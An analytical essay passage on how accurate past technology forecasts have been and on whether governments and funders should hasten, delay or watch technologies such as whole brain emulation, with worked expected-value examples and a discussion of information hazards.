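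A head start matters more if growth accelerates. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival keeps producing four times as much. In the three-doubling example above, the ratio is still four after the leader's third year but reaches eight after its fourth and 32 after its fifth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that the leading country in AI could eventually outproduce all others combined, but only if it tried hard, because trade and the spread of technology would help the others keep up. According to the paper, a country that already produced more than half of the world's output could refuse any trade that reduced its lead. America might plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

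Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states lose the race to AGI but expand their industry fastest. Davidson and colleagues expect power to concentrate in one country or company if software alone drives very fast progress, and to spread across many if progress also needs new chips and factories. In the second case, a country with a large robot industry but no EUV machines could quickly multiply its electricity supply and its weapons, while still depending on others for the chips to run its most advanced AI.

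## How accurate earlier technology forecasts have been

The dates given for the seven technologies are all forecasts, so how far to trust them depends partly on how well people have predicted technology before. Several researchers have checked old collections of forecasts, and they mostly find that between a third and a half came true, and that forecasts about computers came true more often than those about other technologies.

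### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for passing.

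About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated.

The list's 45 per cent success rate would have been respectable if Kahn and Wiener had claimed to be right half the time, but they seem to have been much more confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. That remark is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) points to a second list in the book, of "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave those innovations odds of up to five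 to one, or 83 per cent, so they must have been even surer of the first list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution when estimating how much an unbuilt machine would change AI.

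### Methods and time horizons

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes affected the accuracy of about 300 forecasts. The attributes included the type of technology and where the forecast was published, but only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

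The same group extended the work for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight methods did better than a theoretical random guess, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

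*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by a member of the group, covers only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins took them from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects that included population and the economy as well as technology. She counted a forecast as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 (35 per cent) of the 435 forecasts she could check succeeded. The rate for technology forecasts alone was 37 per cent. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

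| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The table probably exaggerates the gap between its top and bottom rows. Half of the forecasts in the top row come from a United Nations study of urban and rural populations, which change slowly. Nearly all of those in the bottom row come from one report, published in 1964 by the research institute RAND. Some of its entries are odd, such as the prediction that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka was introduced in 1942.

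Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that the time horizon made no difference. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 per cent of the time, and those for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time. Her scoring rule may explain this, because it allows a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a 30-year forecast a window of 18 years.

She also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so doubling every predicted timeline would not be a sensible correction. However, she could measure this only for events that had happened, because a machine that is never built has no date to compare with the forecast.

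### Why the scores prove less than they seem to

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded Mullins's study, advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it, partly because the scoring treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first occur. This produces strange results for other kinds of forecasts.

Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* why he learned so little from this body of work. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a judge would have to decide whether a chess program counts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line drawn through earlier data, so a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy.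 Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their accuracy.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions, mainly about politics and economics. His experts' accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected. In Tetlock's later project, superforecasters still clearly beat chance when forecasting about a year ahead, but ordinary forecasters did not. Some of his first questions ran for 25 years, and in 2023 he and his colleagues reported that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. This is the most careful evidence available, but it is about governments, so an assessor can only guess how well it applies to molecular factories.

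Long-range technology forecasts seem to contain some information but deserve much less confidence than forecasters usually place in them. When a forecast gives probabilities and a testable threshold, as the 2020 quantum computing forecast did, people can at least check later how far off it was.

### Science-fiction writers and their critics

Collections of famous predictions tend to favour people who became famous by being right. Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) tries to avoid this bias by looking at Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had thought hard about technology but were famous for their fiction. The consultancy Arb Research scored predictions from the three writers' nonfiction at the request of Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst, and Karnofsky considered the overall record respectable.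 Epoch AI takes the same view of futurists in defending its own proposal.

The programmer Dan Luu scored a number of well-known futurists and found most of them very inaccurate. Ray Kurzweil, for example, claims that 86 per cent of his 147 predictions were right, counting 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", but Luu's score for him is far lower. Luu rates the internal predictions of Microsoft's managers much more highly, and credits their deep knowledge of the business. A forum post, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, reports that he also counts the futurists' record as evidence against today's attempts to predict problems decades ahead.

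Much of this dispute is about whether to count a loosely worded prediction as correct if something similar exists, or only if the statement was true on the stated date. Karnofsky's way of choosing forecasters is better than picking people famous for their predictions, but three writers are a very small sample. Luu's point about specialist knowledge conflicts with Wise's finding, perhaps because Microsoft's managers were predicting a market they could partly control.

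### Extrapolating costs

Forecasts of cost are easier to test than forecasts of inventions because costs can be tracked as a series of numbers. The two usual methods are a learning curve, in which cost depends on cumulative output, and a time trend, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and several other formulas on 62 technologies. They repeatedly fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its predictions with later costs. Learning curves did best, but time trends were almost as good.

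The near-tie has a simple cause. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, a learning curve with exponent −b becomes

cost = constant × e^(−b × g × t)

which is a time trend. The two methods give different answers only when the growth of output changes. Suppose that cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling. If output doubles every two years, cost falls by 10.6 per cent a year, but if doubling slows to once in five years, it falls by only 4.4 per cent. The launch-price forecast for orbital data centres depends on exactly this kind of assumption about future output.

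A forecaster can also attach an error range. One way is to treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which falls by a steady amount each year plus or minus a random surprise. After t years the typical error in the logarithm is

error = K × √(t + t² / m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly surprise and m is the number of years of past data. The first term covers the surprises still to come. The second covers the possibility that the past average was itself misleading, and it dominates in the long run. The table assumes 30 years of data, an average fall of about 10 per cent a year, and typical surprises of about 15 per cent.

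| Years ahead | Central forecast, as share of today's cost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 30% to 123% |
| 10 | 37% | 13% to 108% |
| 20 | 14% | 2% to 74% |

Even with three decades of good data, the cost in ten years could be anywhere from an eighth of today's to slightly more than today's. The actual range should be wider, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

Some breaks in a trend are foreseeable. A trend must slow as a technology nears a physical limit, as ordinary transistors eventually will. It also slows when one input does not get cheaper. If materials are a fifth of a product's cost and stay the same price while all other costs halve repeatedly, the total falls from 100 to 60, 40, 30 and then 25. These are falls of 40, 33, 25 and 17 per cent, so the slowdown starts well before the total nears its floor of 20. A trend may also break if output stops growing, if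 new safety rules change the required design, or if a seller with few competitors stops passing on its savings.

These methods require historical data, which exist only for technologies that people kept buying. Molecular factories and human brain emulations have no past prices to fit a curve to.

### How often technologies jump

Smooth trends would be poor guides if inventions often produced sudden leaps. In a study published in 2020, AI Impacts looked for such leaps in several dozen technological trends. It measured each one by the number of years of earlier progress it was worth:

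size of jump = (new value − value expected from the trend) / past progress per year

Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, are an example. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from about 4 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, an average of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a new material superconducted at 93 K, a jump of 58 K that would have taken about 140 years at the old rate.

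AI Impacts found ten events that each produced a jump of more than a century in a well-established trend. Besides the superconductor, they include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, and the first intercontinental missile. If 40 trends had a century of data each, ten jumps would give each trend about a 2.5 per cent chance of a jump in any decade. The true rate is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends on someone's suspicion that they contained a jump.

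A large improvement in one measure can also have modest effects. Nearly 40 years after the superconductor record, most of the world's power lines are made of ordinary metal, partly because the new materials are brittle and still need cooling.

Nearly all of these jumps happened where progress had been slow. The definition measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, so the same gain is worth fewer years in a fast-moving field like AI. Training computation has recently grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a jump worth a century would have to be 70 orders of magnitude. Forethought's estimates of all the room left in software, chips and energy add up to about 32. Even a chip 10,000 times as good as today's, available at once and in quantity, would be worth less than six years. A new technology could therefore change AI progress abruptly, but the jump would be worth months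 or a few years of progress rather than centuries. This reasoning does not cover jumps in what AI systems can do, because a small gain in computation might be enough for a new ability.

### Forecasts that failed

People remember Tsiolkovsky's rocket and Clarke's satellites because they worked, and counting only such successes can badly distort an estimate. Suppose that 20 similar proposals led to two working machines, one after 19 years and the other after 41. The next proposal would have a one in ten chance of working, but someone who knew only the successes would expect it to work within about 40 years.

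Nuclear-powered aircraft were physically possible but still failed as a technology. From 1946 the American government paid for work on a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor in ground tests, and they flew a working reactor on a modified bomber powered by ordinary engines. But the shielding needed to protect the crew was very heavy, and a crash could have spread radioactive material over a wide area. Long-range missiles and refuelling in flight also gave the air force most of what it had wanted from the aircraft. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after 15 years and about a billion dollars. Its supporters had compared the aircraft with the bombers of 1946 rather than with what the air force would have by the time the aircraft was ready. Measuring gain over trend is meant to prevent this mistake.

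Fusion power has missed its forecast dates for a different reason. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Physicists knew that fusion worked, since it powers the Sun, but they underestimated how easily a hot plasma becomes unstable and leaks heat. Each solution required a larger machine, which took longer to build. The international reactor ITER was originally due to start in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 and using full fusion fuel in 2039.

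Limited funding explains part of the delay in fusion power. An American plan from 1976 gave several schedules for different budgets, the fastest of which led to a demonstration plant around 1990. Congress never provided enough money for that schedule. People forget that the dates depended on funding, so an assessor should record a forecaster's funding assumptions along with the predicted year.

The failed forecast closest to AI is the one behind the Human Brain Project. In 2009 its future leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union selected the project for about a billion euros of planned funding over a decade. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its narrow aims and its management. The project then changed its leadership and moved towards shared databases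 and computing tools. In 2015 Markram's group published a model of about 31,000 rat neurons, fewer than one for every two million neurons in a human brain. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. The early plan relied heavily on faster computers, but the data needed to build and check such a model did not exist, and researchers still lack most of it.

### Recent forecasts of AI itself

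Forecasters can also be too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to predict progress in a range of technologies. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. In the same exercise, both groups overestimated how quickly cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon from the air would progress.

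One surprising result can't show that either group was badly calibrated, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the institute found the same underestimate on other AI tests, and has since said that its more recent expert panel also underestimates the pace of progress. Forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture overestimated progress, so an assessor has no reason to bring every forecast date forward. There is more reason to do so for software than for machines that need factories, pipelines and permits.

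AI systems now make forecasts too. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model it had tested, though the gap was closing. An AI system could soon overtake the superforecasters on the institute's test, but most of the test's questions have answers within months, so that result would not show whether the system can predict a technology 20 years away.

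## Whether to hasten, delay or watch a technology

Once a government or grantmaker has a range of dates for a technology's arrival and an estimate of its gain over trend, it can try to hasten the technology, try to delay it, or keep watch and decide later. The choice also depends on other developments, because what else exists by then can affect whether an early arrival is good or bad.

### Changing the order of arrival

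Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a ban probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if people can build it without rare materials or large factories. A ban that some people break may still be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a weapon that copies itself. Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

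Bostrom wanted defences against molecular nanotechnology in place before many countries or groups could use it to build weapons. He also wanted superintelligent AI to come before nanotechnology, because it could help people develop those defences quickly, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. But he thought nanotechnology might need to come first if it is important that the first superintelligence be an uploaded human, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

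*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. It describes three kinds of technology worth advancing. A safety technology makes the risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology protects people from the harm, as a vaccine would against an engineered virus. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar panels do in place of coal.

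Past inventions could plausibly have come in a different order. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

### Conditions for success

Sandbrink and colleagues name two conditions. Someone has to foresee a technology's effects, and someone has to be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They find both "sometimes viable". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, keeps this judgement.

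Wise found that forecasters predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves. On timing, Sandberg reviews many attempts to restrict technologies.

| Attempt | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on exporting encryption, 1990s | failed | code is easy to copy and send |
| Ban on American federal money for research that harms embryos, 1996 | research continued | states and private funders paid |
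| Treaty against blinding laser weapons, 1995 | has largely held | little interest in the weapons |
| National bans on human reproductive cloning | have largely held | very little demand |
| Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons | slowed it | scarce materials, difficult engineering, political pressure |

He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small laboratories can do the work cheaply and have strong reasons to. EUV machines are large and only one company sells them, so export controls can delay China even though it badly wants the machines. Discoveries about the brain spread through papers and data files, so they would be much harder for a government to hold back.

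The strategy's third condition is that rivals don't cancel the change in timing. Suppose one country would finish a dangerous technology in 2030 and its rival in 2031. If the first country holds back until 2033, the technology arrives only one year later and the rival gets a two-year lead. Speeding up a protective technology doesn't require a rival's restraint. Sandberg thinks this approach deserves more study, partly because attempts at control are unreliable.

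### The Collingridge dilemma

The main objection comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, who described a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

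Exploratory engineering is a partial answer, since it can show what a machine could do before anyone has invested in it. Governments can sometimes act that early, as they did when they agreed to the treaty on blinding lasers before any army had used such weapons in battle. But the harm was easy to foresee because the weapons were meant to blind people, and it is much harder to foresee what someone might do with a wiring map of the brain.

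Collingridge advised relying less on foresight and choosing reversible options that do little damage if they turn out to be mistakes. A funder could do this by making two-year grants instead of founding an institute.

Bostrom similarly favoured technologies that help against many threats, so that nobody has to predict which one will occur. But his examples show how difficult the choice is, because they included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people now consider threats themselves.

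### Would an emulated mind be safer?

Research towards whole brain emulation is a useful test of these ideas because people who all want AI to be safe disagree about whether to hasten or stop it.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes to AGI: designing it from the ground up, borrowing some principles from the brain, and emulating a particular person. Eth argues that an emulation would be safer than designed AI. An emulation of a decent person would already have compassion and a sense of fairness, which are extremely hard to specify in a program. Psychologists and psychiatrists would know how to look for signs of trouble. Even a dangerous emulation would start out about as capable as a human, so people would probably have time to stop it.

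If brain emulations came first, designed AI would still follow, and would probably become more powerful than any emulation. According to Eth, this is why Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, leaned towards developing designed AI first. Humanity has to get through the transition to designed AI anyway, so developing emulations beforehand adds a second risk. Eth replies that emulated researchers, selected for intelligence and good character, would manage that transition better than biological humans could.

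Eth's reply depends partly on speed. He cites Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a limit of about five times human speed, with each emulation costing about $40,000 an hour to run. Eth also expects minor errors in an emulation to matter little, because brains are resilient to small disturbances. The memo suggests that uploading someone could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane", given how strongly drugs and small genetic differences affect people.

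### The danger of getting halfway

Another objection to promoting brain emulation is that much of the same research also leads towards brain-inspired AI, which might arrive first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI more dangerous than either emulation or designed AI, because it would be messier than designed AI but would lack an emulation's human values. He therefore suggested that promoting designed AI might be better even if emulation would be the safest outcome.

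Eth accepts the danger and draws it as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as AI becomes more like a brain and then rises steeply as it approaches a full emulation. He proposes hastening only tools that emulation needs more than brain-inspired AI does, such as tiny probes that could record activity inside the cells of a living brain. But he also says such probes would help neuroscientists work out how neural circuits function, which is the knowledge that brain-inspired AI needs.

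Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that designed AI built by humans carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 5 per cent risk, but emulated researchers then cut the risk from designed AI to 10 per cent. The total risk with emulation first is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

so emulation looks better. Now suppose that the research sometimes yields brain-inspired AI instead, with a 40 per cent risk. If that happens more than about 22 per cent of the time, the average risk rises above 20 per cent, and the research does more harm than good.

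*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, argues that the research is much more likely to help AI companies than to produce a finished emulation. Long before a project could emulate a whole brain, it would learn to emulate important parts of it, such as the way neurons learn. AI companies would quickly use those parts, and they are better equipped to do so than the project is to finish. The post concludes that the research would be harmful until it fully succeeded, which it probably wouldn't.

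The post considers and rejects several solutions. Keeping the project secret would require a large organisation to avoid leaks for many years. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the model would make it more capable but less human, which would remove the reason for trusting it. Leaving out the rules of learning would keep the most dangerous knowledge from spreading, but according to the post, the result would probably be no more useful than a language model.

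A commenter on the post agrees with it about projects that aim at a full emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, which small laboratories already study. A whole-brain map would reveal more about the few thousand small groups of neurons behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Researchers now characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate the work would take centuries. Understanding these drives might help people build AI with good motives.

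The post's author replies that this may be right for some projects, but that funders can't reliably tell which ones. People have often claimed that their work would speed up AI slightly but make it much safer, with bad results. The commenter calls it an overreaction to dismiss every such claim because earlier ones were wrong. The two disagree most about how much time before AGI they would give up for progress on making it safe.

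### How $100 million becomes one day

An appendix to the memo, mostly the work of an AI model, estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation research would bring AI forward. It multiplies two fractions:

years gained = neuroscience's share of AI progress × ($100 million / yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

The result of the calculation does not depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI is twice as far away, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but the $100 million is half as large a share of the total spending.

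| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time by which AI comes forward | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The calculation for the last row gives a single total. The appendix mistakenly labels it as days "per year of AI timeline", which would mean eight days over ten years.

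The result depends mainly on how much of AI progress comes from neuroscience. In an appendix, the memo's author lists 20 major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the idea of a neural network and a design for recognising images, both from before 1990. Spending on relevant neuroscience is also no more than about 2 per cent of spending on AI research. He puts neuroscience's share of progress at 3 per cent on average, although he considers zero the most likely value. The average is higher because he allows a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and saves five years.

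Yearly spending matters less, though the memo gives three different figures for it. At $500 million a year, the central estimate rises to 2.2 days, and at $4 billion it falls to about a quarter of a day.

The calculation assumes that the investment would affect AI as much as average neuroscience spending has in the past. Critics of emulation research worry instead about a focused project that gets further than any before it. If $100 million had a one in 1,000 chance of yielding a discovery that brought AI forward by two years, the expected effect would be 0.7 days, almost the same as the memo's estimate. If the chance were one in 100, it would be about a week. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between those odds.

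The memo's author calls a day "essentially negligible", but his estimate of the benefit is tiny too. He assumes that emulation would help only if governments halted AI development for long enough to finish it. In his model, the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the investment saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is about

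h × Δ × e^(−h × T)

which is highest when h is 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, or nine days, that gives 0.9 per cent. He lowers it to 0.3 per cent, because the halt is unlikely to have exactly the length at which the saved time matters most. He then multiplies by a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful and that such a halt happens, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time:

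0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 3 in a million

The lost 0.8 days could easily outweigh this. On the memo's own central figures, the investment does more harm than good if one more year to prepare for AGI would reduce existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Most people worried enough about AI to consider funding emulation probably think a year would reduce it by more than that. If neuroscience contributes nothing to AI, the investment does more good than harm, so even a very small acceleration needs a proper estimate.

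### Fund now, keep watch or ignore

Many decisions are more about when to prepare for a technology than whether it is good. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on a programme that would prevent $1 billion of damage if it were finished by the time the technology arrived. If AGI arrived before the technology, the programme would be worthless.

- It can fund the programme now.
- It can spend $2 million on making plans and watching for agreed warning signs, and start the programme only when one appears.
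- It can ignore the technology.

Let p be the chance that the technology arrives before AGI, and q the chance that the warning comes early enough to finish the programme. In millions of dollars, the expected values are

fund now: 1,000p − 100

keep watch: 900pq − 2

and zero for ignoring it. Suppose that the warning could come at any time from zero to ten years ahead, with equal probability. Then q is 80 per cent if the programme takes two years and 20 per cent if it takes eight.

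| Chance of arriving before AGI | Fund now | Watch, 2-year programme | Watch, 8-year programme | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −99 | −1.3 | −1.8 | ignore |
| 5% | −50 | +34 | +7 | watch |
| 20% | +100 | +142 | +34 | watch if it takes 2 years, fund now if it takes 8 |
| 60% | +500 | +430 | +106 | fund now |

Waiting is riskier when a programme takes longer, so the government should fund an eight-year programme immediately if p is above about 12 per cent, but a two-year programme only if p is above about 35 per cent. The figures in the "fund now" column apply only if a programme started today would finish in time. An eight-year programme might not, if the technology or AGI could arrive within five years.

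With these stakes, Snodin's 1 to 2 per cent probability for advanced nanotechnology would justify watching for signs, such as academics who stop publishing, if preparation were quick. If preparation took eight years, watching would barely be worthwhile.

A warning sign has to be specific to be useful. "Someone has emulated a fly" would have set off an alarm in March, when Eon Systems released its video. Each false alarm in the example wastes $100 million, so at a 5 per cent chance of arrival, a one in three risk of a false alarm would remove nearly all the value of watching a two-year programme. A better sign would be a model that predicts how a small animal's behaviour changes as it learns, tested on animals its builders had not used to make it.

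That sign could come early. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives rough dates in an article that the memo quotes. If researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

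### When to publish an assessment

An assessment can also change the outcome it predicts. If a report predicts that a rival will have a new weapon in five years, a government may start its own crash programme, and the rival may change its plans too if its officials read the report.

Bostrom later used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He included detailed instructions, the bare idea that something is possible, and the attention that people draw to a known idea by treating it as important. A finding that a technology is feasible can provide instructions, show that the technology is possible, and draw attention to it. In *Existential Risks*, he imagined that designs for destructive nanomachines were already on the internet when a laboratory built the first machine able to make them. Exploratory engineering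 could produce such designs, and nobody could withdraw them once they had spread.

Secrecy also does harm, because it prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, at Leo Szilard's urging, held back a measurement showing that pure graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. A later German measurement wrongly suggested that it couldn't, and German physicists relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians dispute how much the error mattered, but Fermi's paper could have corrected it. Similarly, outsiders can't correct errors in an assessment they can't see. Brunton and her colleagues could test Eon's claims about its virtual fly within two weeks because the company had made them in public.

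The two sides in the emulation dispute also disagree about publishing. The researcher who wrote the post now thinks a theoretical paper he co-wrote on reasoning under uncertainty probably shouldn't have appeared, because it might have helped AI developers slightly. The commenter replies that by that standard nobody could publish any safety research, and suggests asking whether people need a discovery to build AGI. If they do, someone will publish it before AGI arrives anyway, so a safety researcher gains little by publishing it sooner. If they don't, it may never appear unless someone who cares about safety works on it.

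Publishing an assessment of an unbuilt technology can help people who would misuse it, but it can also help others correct it or prepare defences. Publishing the cost of an orbital data centre reveals little to SpaceX or its rivals, and lets other analysts correct the figures. Gidney's estimate of what it would take to break encryption could interest an attacker, but it also helps defenders judge how soon they need to replace their systems. A small group might be able to use a workable design for a self-replicating weapon before anyone had a defence. An assessor who finds such a design can show it to a few trusted reviewers first, and publish the general conclusion without it.
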